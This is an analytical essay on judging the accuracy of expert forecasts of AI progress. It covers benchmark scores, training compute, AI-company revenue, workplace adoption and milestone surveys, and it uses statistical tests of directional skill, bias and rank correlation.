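When forecasts are combined by taking their mean, accuracy is 9.1 percentage points higher when more forecasters agree (95% interval 3.0 to 15.2), which makes agreement look like a useful sign of reliability. When they are combined by taking the most common direction, the difference is −1.1 points (−7.5 to 5.3), so there is no clear association. The two rules always gave the same answer when at least six forecasters agreed. When fewer agreed, a few large forecasts could outweigh the majority, and they were wrong often enough to pull the mean's accuracy below 50%.

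The choice of aggregate also affects whether the group beats a rule of always saying "up", which was right 50.8% of the time. The mean did worse than that rule and the majority did better. Choosing the better of two aggregates afterwards is the same error as choosing the best band, so this result doesn't show that majority voting works. Ramdowar added the majority results in a second version of the preprint and reports them alongside the original ones, without choosing between them. The results come from four overlapping periods. Ramdowar founded the company that runs the forecasting platform, and outsiders can't simply rerun the analysis because the data behind the outcomes aren't fully public.

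Surveys about AI usually report medians, which avoid part of this problem. If more than half of the forecasters are above the reference value, so is the median, however extreme the others are. But with a materiality band, the median can differ from the most common call. If three forecasters say "up", two say "flat" and two say "down", the most common call is "up" and the median is "flat". A registered plan therefore has to name the aggregate as well as the band. An evaluator who has already tried several bands and aggregates can still run the permutation test, provided they repeat the search over all the combinations they tried on every shuffled record.

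## The record on benchmark scores

No published study appears to have run any of these tests on expert forecasts of AI progress, and the existing checks of those forecasts measure accuracy. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts what research the field needed, and checking earlier forecasts was among the highest priorities.

One of the earliest records comes from a tournament that Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that tracks AI, ran from December 2018 to December 2019. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), participants made 2,700 predictions, and those that had resolved had an average Brier score of 0.146, notably better than an uninformed forecaster's. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25. But if, say, 82% of the events didn't happen, a forecaster who gave every event an 18% chance would score 0.148 without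 being able to tell one event from another.

Later analyses have the same limitation. Metaculus found that its AI forecasts robustly beat naive baselines. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites work that found these forecasts significantly better than chance, though worse than the site's average.

Each individual record can provide some evidence about direction against the baseline, direction against the trend, and bias, and the results often differ.

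### Steinhardt's contests

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews a contest that Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned in 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The two most important benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from exams up to postgraduate level.

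The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, the forecasters had considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely. On MMLU, they predicted a rise from 44% to 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%. Their forecast was also slightly too low on a video-recognition benchmark (73.0% against 75.3%). It was too high on the fourth benchmark (70.4% against 66.6%), which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading changes to a picture.

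Measured against the baseline, the forecasts for MATH and MMLU both predicted the right direction. The MATH score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model announced on the day the question resolved, and Steinhardt says it raised the record from 7%. If the question had resolved a day earlier, the score would have been almost unchanged. The forecast of 12.7% would then have been too high, and if even a one-point band had counted as "no change", the prediction of "up" would have been wrong.

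The benchmark scores showed no useful trend to compare these forecasts with. The best MATH score was about 7% when the benchmark appeared in January 2021 and 6.9% that summer. Planned Obsolescence gives 44% for MMLU both at its release in September 2020 and in 2021. Extrapolating from those figures predicts no change, so any forecast of a rise was also a forecast of faster-than-trend progress.

The second year allows a proper comparison. In July 2022 the Hypermind median for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. MMLU's odds had grown 2.64-fold, from 0.79 at 44% to 2.08 at 67.5%. If that growth took the ten and a half months since August 2021, the log-odds rule predicts

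$$O = 2.08 \times 2.64^{12/10.5} = 6.3, \qquad T = \frac{6.3}{7.3} = 86\%$$

Measuring the trend from the benchmark's release in September 2020 instead gives 78%. The Hypermind forecast implied slower progress than either trend. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%, above the lower trend and almost equal to the higher one, so the forecasters were on the wrong side of the trend as well as too low.

Steinhardt also registered his own forecasts that July. The June 2023 outcome on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so his median was slightly too high. The same rule puts the trend for that date at 86% to 95%, depending on the starting date. His median for 2024 was 80.7%, which is below that range, so he must have expected slower progress than the trend for 2023, and progress was slower.

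He had also published his reasons. He correctly expected MMLU scores to rise mainly because developers would build larger general-purpose models. On MATH, he named most of the sources of improvement but forgot that larger models would also learn from more data. A forecaster who was right for the reasons he gave is less likely to have been lucky, but two benchmarks are a small sample.

### What the tournament participants thought was unlikely

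XPT participants had an advantage over the first Hypermind forecasters, because Minerva's result was public before XPT forecasts closed in October 2022. One XPT participant cited the Hypermind contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group gave to the results AI systems eventually achieved. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the last row concerns gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

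| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All eight probabilities are below one half. They presumably refer to a result at least as good as the actual one, in which case a probability below 50% only means that the outcome was above the group's median. They don't count as eight wrong predictions of "no", because the thresholds were taken from the outcomes. Nobody asked in 2022 whether the MATH score would pass the particular level it later reached.

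The probabilities are better evidence of bias. For a calibrated forecaster, the chance given to a result at least as good as the actual one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and it averages 50%. The experts averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. If four such probabilities are independent and sum to $s$, where $s$ is at most 1, a calibrated forecaster would get a sum that low with probability

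$$\frac{s^4}{4!}$$

The superforecasters' probabilities for the four outcomes sum to 0.389, which gives a p-value of 0.001. The experts' sum to 0.985, which gives 0.04. These p-values assume that the outcomes were independent, which is doubtful because better language models raised all four results together. If the outcomes were effectively a single event, the p-values would be closer to 0.10 and 0.25. The superforecasters were probably biased, but the evidence that the experts were biased is weaker.

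The experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was probably too low, but it got the direction right. According to Steinhardt, their median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. They gave the actual result a 21.4% chance, so it was probably between those two figures. The best score when forecasts closed was 50.3%, so the experts were right that scores would rise. Extending a log-odds trend through the Minerva jump gives more than 97%, so they were also right that progress would be slower than that trend. Hardly anyone would have trusted a trend based on one jump, which is a reason to give this second success little weight.

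### LEAP's benchmark questions

LEAP's 339 experts are made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. This variety adds only limited information. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the groups' forecasts in pairs on questions about AI progress and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 20.

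The median expert expected scores on FrontierMath to rise from 19% to 75% by the start of 2031. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. If the score holds on the problems that LEAP uses, AI passed the experts' forecast more than four years early. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public had expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030.

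Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026. He correctly predicted that the score would rise, but his forecast was more than 60 points too low. The best score had gone from 2% to 19% in about five months, which gives 87% by the end of 2026 on a linear trend and practically 100% on a log-odds trend. Todd predicted slower progress than either trend. He was wrong about the linear trend, which the score has outpaced so far, but progress will almost certainly remain slower than the log-odds trend, as he predicted.

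On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. Todd says AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025, but he names neither the model nor the problem set. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the third-quarter subset had 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Eight out of 15 is 53%, so the two figures could differ by only three problems, perhaps because they refer to different models or quarters.

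According to the same comment, the best earlier models had each solved only one problem, for a baseline of about 7%. The experts' forecast of 14% therefore meant one more solved problem. With no band, they correctly predicted "up", but with a 10-point band their forecast counts as "flat" and missed a material rise.

A noise band would be much wider. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, a rise on a 15-problem test must exceed 27 percentage points to be distinguished from sampling error. The rise from one problem to five was 26.7 points. The rule for resolving the question also favours high outcomes, because a good score on one quarter's problems still counts even if later scores are lower. A model that can solve 20% of such problems would get at least five out of 15 right 16% of the time. Over four independent sets, it would do so at least once about half the time.

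Forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are a better test of direction against the trend, because the measure has a history. The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Todd says that AI had already reached three hours in April. If that happened before the survey opened, the baseline was out of date and part of the predicted rise had already occurred.

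There are 255 days from 20 April to the end of the year. If the horizon doubles every 212 days, as it did over the long run, it will reach

$$1.5 \times 2^{255/212} = 3.45 \text{ hours}$$

The expert and superforecaster medians are almost exactly on the long-run trend. A doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6 hours. The public's forecast is already too low. The experts' forecast will also be too low unless progress almost stops, but it was so close to the trend that it hardly counts as a prediction that progress would be faster or slower than the trend.

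This fits Todd's explanation of his own early errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, so he missed that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Both habits make forecasts too low when growth is fast and scores start near zero. He says he had corrected them by the end of 2025. He graded his own forecasts, which is a reason for some caution about his account, although it includes two forecasts he describes as much too slow.

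One milestone may also turn out to have been easier than the panel thought. An AI system seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take years. If the solution stands and meets LEAP's conditions, the median expert's 60% chance by 2040 will count as a correct "yes". His own 7% chance by December 2027 would count as a wrong "no" if confirmation comes in time. The same person could have made both forecasts and been right or wrong depending on the date in the question.

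### Too low is not the same as wrong about direction

The next table compares the three findings. "No usable trend" means the measure had too little history or the rules give conflicting results for the outcome.

| Question and forecaster | Baseline | Forecast | Outcome | Against baseline | Against trend | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022, Hypermind | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | right | no usable trend | too low |
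| MMLU, June 2022, Hypermind | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% | right | no usable trend | too low |
| MMLU, June 2023, Hypermind | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% | right | wrong | too low |
| MATH, June 2023, contest organiser | 50.3% | just above 69.6% | 69.6% | right | right | slightly too high |
| MATH, 2024, XPT experts | 50.3% | 80% | above 80% | right | right | too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026, one LEAP panelist | 19% | 32% | at least 94% | right | no usable trend | too low |
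| FrontierMath, start of 2031, LEAP experts | 19% | 75% | at least 94% | right | no usable trend | too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026, LEAP experts | 7% | 14% | at least 33% | right | no usable trend | too low |
| METR 80% horizon, end of 2026, LEAP experts | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | at least 3.1 hours | right | open | open |

Every forecast was right about the direction of change from the baseline, but so was anyone who simply predicted that scores would rise. Only three rows can be judged against the trend, and the forecasts were right in two of them. All three forecasts were for slower progress than the trend, so the agreement expected by chance is also two out of three. On this evidence, the forecasters could be people who always predict "slower", whatever the benchmark.

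Seven of the eight errors that can be judged were in the same direction. This suggests a bias, even though several rows share a benchmark or a forecaster. It doesn't show whether the forecasters had directional skill, because forecasters with the same bias can have perfect skill or none. Suppose the trend predicts 80% on four benchmarks, and the outcomes are 66%, 66%, 96% and 96%. One forecaster predicts 51%, 51%, 81% and 81%, and another predicts 66% every time. Both are 15 points too low on average, and neither is ever too high. The first correctly predicts whether each outcome will be above or below the trend. The second always predicts below the trend and is right twice, the number expected by chance.

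The first forecaster's bias would also be easy to correct. Anyone who noticed it could add 15 points to each forecast and get the right answers, but adding 15 points to the second forecaster's answers would still not separate benchmarks with fast progress from those with slow progress.

Bias can look like skill when two groups are compared. The XPT's experts gave all four results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, and LEAP's experts expected higher scores on FrontierMath than the public did. The experts' forecasts were closer to the outcome in every case. But while progress is surprisingly fast, a group that habitually gives higher forecasts will look more accurate in all such comparisons, even if its members know nothing about the particular benchmark.

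It is reasonable to doubt that forecasters are biased at all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the median respondent in the AI Digest survey as basically right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, fairly close on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, and clearly wrong only on Cybench. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the forecasts were 6.6 points too low on average, with a standard error of 6.0. That is compatible with no bias, and the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high.

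However, these respondents forecast only a year ahead, and many had already seen o3's results. Their FrontierMath median was close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The survey is a reason to doubt that all forecasters underestimate all benchmarks, but it doesn't outweigh the much larger misses in the other records.

Metaculus forecasters also overestimated some benchmark scores. They expected a score of 80.6 on the hard part of QuALITY by January 2025, but *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* (2022) resolved at 69.7, below their lower quartile. Open Philanthropy found, however, that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated benchmark progress overall. Among 32 Metaculus questions about benchmarks that resolved between June 2021 and February 2023, the median forecast was too pessimistic on 20, too optimistic on 11 and exactly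 right on one. If the questions were independent, unbiased forecasts would have a 7.5% chance of being too pessimistic at least that often.

Those older questions are unusual because some of the records stalled. On WikiSQL, a test of turning ordinary questions into database queries, the best score was 87.8% in both June 2021 and February 2023. The median forecasts for those dates were 87.8% and 91.6%, so forecasters expected an increase that didn't happen. On COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, they expected almost no change by June 2021, but a new system then beat the record by more than a point. Questions where the score could realistically stay flat can help identify forecasters who always predict a rise. Older benchmarks are a good place to look for such questions because developers may have stopped trying to beat them.

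### Which benchmarks would move most

Forecasters could also show skill by predicting which benchmarks would gain most. Forecasts that are generally too low don't affect this test much, because subtracting the same number of points from every forecast doesn't change their order.

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the forecast gains and the actual gains from largest to smallest, takes the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each benchmark, and calculates

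$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The AI Digest survey has four benchmarks scored in percentages. Here are the gains in points from the earlier baselines, with ranks in brackets:

| Benchmark | Forecast gain | Actual gain | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 38 (1) | 38.7 (3) | 4 |
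| OSWorld | 35.5 (2) | 48.1 (1) | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33 (3) | 25.9 (4) | 1 |
| Cybench | 27 (4) | 47 (2) | 4 |

The last column sums to 10, so $\rho = 1 - 60/60 = 0$. The later baselines include o3's scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified:

| Benchmark | Forecast gain | Actual gain | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 35.5 (1) | 48.1 (1) | 0 |
| Cybench | 27 (2) | 47 (2) | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16.3 (3) | 9.2 (4) | 1 |
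| FrontierMath | 16 (4) | 16.7 (3) | 1 |

Now the sum is 2, and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. The forecasts and final scores are the same in both tables, so the two different starting points account for the change from no relationship to a strong one.

Even the correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence. Four of the 24 possible orders of four benchmarks give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a forecaster who ranked the benchmarks at random would do at least this well one time in six. Only the exact order, which has a probability of 1/24 (4.2%), would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The forecast gains for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath differ by just 0.3 points, and the correlation would have been 1 if their order had been reversed.

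Part of the correlation also requires no forecasting skill, because the evaluator subtracts the same baseline from the forecast and from the outcome. A benchmark that starts high has little room to rise, and anyone can see that in advance. Predicting the same final score for all four benchmarks would give a correlation of 0.4 with either set of baselines. The respondents' correlation was higher than that with the later baselines and lower with the earlier ones.

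The results also depend on the unit. In log-odds, the correlations become 0.2 and 0.6. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, forecasters expected a larger gain in points on MMLU (13 points) than on MATH (6 points), but MATH scores rose more. In log-odds, they correctly forecast a larger gain on MATH.

Surveys of broader milestones suggest that experts struggle to predict which areas of AI will advance fastest. According to Planned Obsolescence, machine-learning experts surveyed in 2016 were reasonably well calibrated overall, but AI then improved more slowly than they expected at games and robotics and faster at language and programming. Their overall calibration was good partly because these errors offset each other.

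A convincing test would need many more benchmarks. If the true rank correlation were 0.5, about 25 independent benchmarks would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. More would be needed if scores on different benchmarks rise together with each new model.

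## The record on compute, revenue and deployment

In the Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, most forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, but forecasters tended to expect too much on questions about computing power, research papers and the economy.

Open Philanthropy commissioned the questions in 2019, with resolution dates from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 had a clear answer. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each outcome fell within Metaculus's forecast distribution. Outcomes for compute and the number of papers tended to fall in the lower part of the distribution. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than forecast, but chance could explain the difference. When Prieto pooled all the questions, including those on benchmarks, the errors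 cancelled out and a test found no bias.

Forecasts that were too high were often far too high. In this tournament, more than half of the outcomes that fell below a forecaster's median also fell below their 10th percentile, compared with the one in five expected if forecasters were calibrated.

Prieto measured accuracy with a log score, which compares the probability density a forecast gives to the actual value with the density of a uniform distribution over the question's range. A forecast that does as well as the uniform distribution scores zero. The tournament average was 0.701, well below the 2.17 average for all Metaculus questions of this type, and about 70% of the forecasts scored above zero.

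That 70% does not measure how often forecasters got the direction right, because a forecast can score well without predicting a direction. Suppose a measure stands at 45 on a range from 0 to 100, and a forecaster spreads all their probability evenly between 40 and 50, which gives a rise and a fall equal odds. If the outcome is 47, their density is ten times the uniform one, and their log score is 2.3 in natural logarithms.

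The finding about compute also needs a caveat, because some of the questions were about the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers. Prieto notes that these machines mostly run numerical simulations and that some of the fastest have no GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI models. Most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about how people forecast compute now.

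### Training compute can fall

The size of the largest training run to date can't fall, because it is a record, but a company's newest model can use less compute than its last one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier full generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the trend value for GPT-5 at $10^{27}$ operations for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Someone who extrapolated that trend would have been wrong about both the direction and the size of the change from GPT-4.5.

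The reason was a shift towards post-training, which refines a model after pretraining. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a company using new techniques could cut its pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep its post-training spending at $2 million, and get the same performance. Competition also left OpenAI little time to apply these techniques to a larger model.

Other measures of compute still rose. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Across the industry, the largest training runs were growing five-fold a year, a rate that would give a 56-fold increase over two and a half years. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A forecast of a ten-fold increase would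 therefore have been too high for most state-of-the-art models and too low for the largest training runs. A forecasting question about "training compute" has to specify which models it covers and whether experiments count.

Epoch AI also forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. This is a useful test of directional skill because training compute had just fallen and could have stayed down. Scoring the forecast requires an estimate of GPT-6's training compute.

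### Outcomes that nobody publishes

Compute estimates have become scarce for closed systems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited public records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had estimates. Costa chose the systems partly because they had the records the audit needed, so these shares don't describe the whole industry.

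The gaps can distort an evaluation as well as shrink it. If the largest training runs are secret, the largest known run may stay the same size while the true maximum rises, and a correct forecast of "up" will look wrong. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, the creator of a market on the AI 2027 scenario had to ask traders for evidence about whether any public model had used $10^{27}$ operations. The resolution then depends on how hard people look and what the companies disclose.

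Measures with plenty of data can depend heavily on one source. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in Costa's record. When METR changed its task suite, the scale changed too. Across seven systems with scores on both versions, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. By that estimate, if someone correctly forecast a four-fold rise on the old tasks, the new ones would show a 5.3-fold rise, and an evaluator using them would wrongly conclude that progress had been faster than forecast. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 2.0-fold to 2.6-fold.

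### Revenue

Companies' revenue should be a better test of direction than a record score, which cannot fall, because revenue can drop and reported figures appear several times a year. So far, though, it has mostly tested how fast people expected revenue to rise.

LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. According to Todd, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives the combined figure as $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The next table uses the start of 2026 as the baseline. It includes Todd's forecast of $225 billion for "frontier revenue", which may cover more companies than these two.

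| Reference for the end of 2026 | Value | Superforecasters ($90 billion) | Todd ($225 billion) | Outcome by August ($105 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $30 billion | up | up | up |
| Same growth as in 2024 (3.1-fold) | $93 billion | slower | faster | faster |
| Same growth as in 2025 (4.7-fold) | $141 billion | slower | faster | open |

The superforecasters' forecast in the second row is "slower" by only $3 billion, so almost any materiality band would make it "on trend". In the third row, they clearly expected growth to slow. Revenue would have to rise another 34% between August and December to prove them wrong. If it kept doubling every four months, that would take less than two months.

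The companies seem to have expected slower growth too. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI budgeted for about 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic projected four-fold growth or less. Anthropic started the year at $9 billion, so its projection implied at most $36 billion, while Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's recent trend, seven-fold a year, implied $63 billion. Anthropic reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, so unless revenue falls before December, growth will have been faster than the trend, not slower as the company projected. This isn't necessarily a forecasting error, because a company has good reasons to give investors a number it expects to beat.

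Adding the two companies' revenues together can also mislead, because when customers buy through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only its share of the payment and Anthropic counts the full price. If Anthropic's share of their combined sales grows, the total can rise faster than it would if both companies used the same method.

### AI at work

The clearest case of a baseline problem is LEAP's question about the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* lists median expert forecasts of 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. The panelists had seen a baseline of 2%, which researchers later revised to about 4.1%. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) attributes revisions of the 2024 survey results to a change in question order.

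According to Todd, the actual figure for the end of 2025 was 5.7%. The experts forecast 4%, which falls between the two baselines, so the question is a poor test of direction.

The revised figures also show that the experts overestimated growth in the share, even though their forecast of 4% was too low. They expected the share to double, from 2% to 4%, but it rose by only 39%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. Judged only by its level, the forecast would look like another case of experts underestimating AI.

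The forecasts for the end of 2027 and the end of 2030 have not resolved yet. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports a share of 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026. If the share keeps rising as it has since late 2024, it will reach about 8.5% by the end of 2027 on a linear trend and 9.7% on an exponential one, so the forecast of 8% is slightly slower than both. By the end of 2030, the linear trend gives about 13% and the exponential trend about 23%. The forecast of 18% is between them, so whether it counts as faster or slower depends on which trend is used.

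Businesses have made shorter-term forecasts of their own AI use. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* describes a working paper by Highfill and Samuels, who compared firms' six-month forecasts with actual use. On average, the forecasts were within two percentage points of actual use. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectations. The errors changed sign, unlike those on most benchmarks.

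An error of two points may still be large for a measure that moves slowly. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. At that rate, a share of 10% would rise by about three points in six months, so a forecast of no change would miss by about three points, only one more than the firms did. The Census Bureau also changed its method in late 2025, so an evaluator shouldn't count a jump in the series at that point as a rise in AI use.

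Allen also shows how much measured AI adoption depends on the choice of survey. At the end of 2025, about 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. A forecast of 30% "adoption" would count as "up" from the first figure and "down" from the other two.

Another of LEAP's deployment questions, on annual private investment in AI, may give a better test in the future. Murphy and colleagues report a median expert forecast of $260 billion for 2030, twice the 2024 figure. Investment could plausibly fall over that period, so a forecaster who always says "up" could be wrong.

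### Milestones: by the date or not

A milestone such as "AI writes a top-forty song" has no level that can rise or fall, so a directional forecast is either "yes" or "no" by a deadline, or "earlier" or "later" than a reference date. The reference date must come from a source other than the forecaster, because comparing the event with the forecaster's own median date shows only whether that date was too early or too late.

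The best record of yes-or-no calls comes from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked 32 narrow tasks in February 2023 and judged that AI had achieved 10 of them. The researchers' forecasts implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.19, where lower is better. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share AI achieved, would have scored 0.215, although nobody knew that share in advance. Moving all the forecast dates 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer would have worsened the researchers' score to 0.26 or 0.27, respectively.

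These figures also allow a directional test. Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, putting 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. Only two tables of outcomes by forecast level fit those counts as well as the total of 10 achieved tasks and a Brier score that rounds to 0.19. Wherever two results are joined by "or", the first always comes from the same table and the second from the other.

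| | Achieved | Not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Called "yes" (50% or more) | 5 or 6 | 3 or 2 |
| Called "no" (below 50%) | 5 or 4 | 19 or 20 |

The hit rate is 75% or 81%, compared with 59% expected by chance. Always saying "no" would have been right 69% of the time. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.042 or 0.005, and the Peirce score is 0.36 or 0.51.

This is better evidence of directional skill than anything in the benchmark records, because both the calls and the outcomes varied. But it depends on Levermore's judgments, and his 90% interval for the number of achieved tasks ran from 7 to 15. In the weaker table, counting one more of the "no" tasks as achieved would raise the p-value to 0.07. The tasks also aren't independent, since one advance in language models can settle several of them. And the researchers could tell nearly feasible tasks from distant ones, which doesn't require knowing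 whether AI as a whole would speed up or slow down.

Levermore's scoring predates GPT-4, so AI has probably achieved some of the other 22 tasks since. The survey also asked some researchers how likely each task was within ten years, and those forecasts came due in 2026. The wording of the question can change whether a forecast counts as a "yes" or a "no". Researchers asked to name a year gave a top-forty hit an even chance within ten years, which is on the line between the two, but those asked for a probability within ten years said 27.5%, which is a clear "no".

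### Milestones that haven't happened yet

An evaluator who scores only the milestones that AI has already reached will nearly always find that forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, because a milestone whose forecast date is still in the future is counted only if AI reached it early.

| | Forecast date has passed | Forecast date is still ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | earlier or later than forecast | earlier than forecast |
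| Not reached | later than forecast | open |

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 milestones a median of ten years and assumes that any milestone not yet reached has the same chance of being reached each year. Each has a 24% chance of being reached within four years, so the forecaster expects about five by then. If exactly five are reached, the forecast was very accurate, but a list of only those five would make the forecaster look badly wrong, because each came at least six years before its median date.

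Levermore avoided this error by counting the 22 tasks that AI had not achieved. In general, an evaluator should fix a checking date and compare the number of milestones reached by then with the sum of the probabilities that forecasters gave for that date. Individual open milestones also carry information. If $F(c)$ is the stated probability of arrival by the checking date $c$, an unreached milestone can earn a log score of

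$$\ln\bigl(1 - F(c)\bigr)$$

and a reached one earns the logarithm of the probability density at its arrival date. A forecaster who gave a 24% chance of arrival by now scores −0.27 on an open milestone, while one who gave 80% scores −1.61. The second forecaster is already losing points, although the milestone may still arrive tomorrow.

Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an important open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, the biggest surprise of that year. If the researchers thought the chance was the same every year, their forecast gave it about a 4% chance of happening that early. That is a serious miss on an important question. But we should expect about one such surprise among 25 milestones with similar forecasts, so the result needs to be judged alongside the survey's other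 milestones, including those not yet reached.

### A scenario that was too fast and still right

*AI 2027* gave dates for a long sequence of events. The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario and, according to Todd, most recently found that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. At 80% of that pace, an event that the scenario placed a year ahead would take 15 months.

Overall, progress was therefore slower than the scenario predicted, but the scenario was right that it would be faster than most forecasters expected. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

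The scenario's dates were the ones its authors considered most likely, not their medians. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the most likely date comes before the median, so more than half of events should arrive after their most likely dates. We should therefore expect some lateness even if the authors' probabilities were right.

### Half credit and missing base rates

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next year, which its authors grade in the following edition. As of July 2026, the record for predictions from 2018 to 2024 was 31 hits, 8 partials and 20 misses. The ten predictions from 2025 added 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses. A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as the size of the change or the company involved.

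| Treatment of partials | 2018–2024 (59 predictions) | 2025 (10 predictions) | All 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as misses | 53% | 20% | 48% |
| Half credit | 59% | 45% | 57% |
| Counted as hits | 66% | 70% | 67% |

2025 was the authors' worst year on the strict count, but slightly better than their average if only direction matters. They decide which predictions count as partly correct, and they warn readers to be suspicious of those grades.

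None of these percentages shows skill without a base rate. The authors reasonably reject a coin flip as the comparison, because most of their predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, but they don't estimate how often such events happen. If similar events happen 20% of the time, 33 full hits out of 69 is far more than the 14 or so expected by chance, but if they happen 45% of the time, chance would give about 31. Assuming the predictions are independent, the strict record is significant at the 5% level only if the average base rate is below about 37%.

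The Pesaran–Timmermann test can't give us the number of hits to beat, because every prediction is a "yes". One solution would be to ask outside forecasters for a probability on each prediction when the report comes out, and use the sum of those probabilities as that number.

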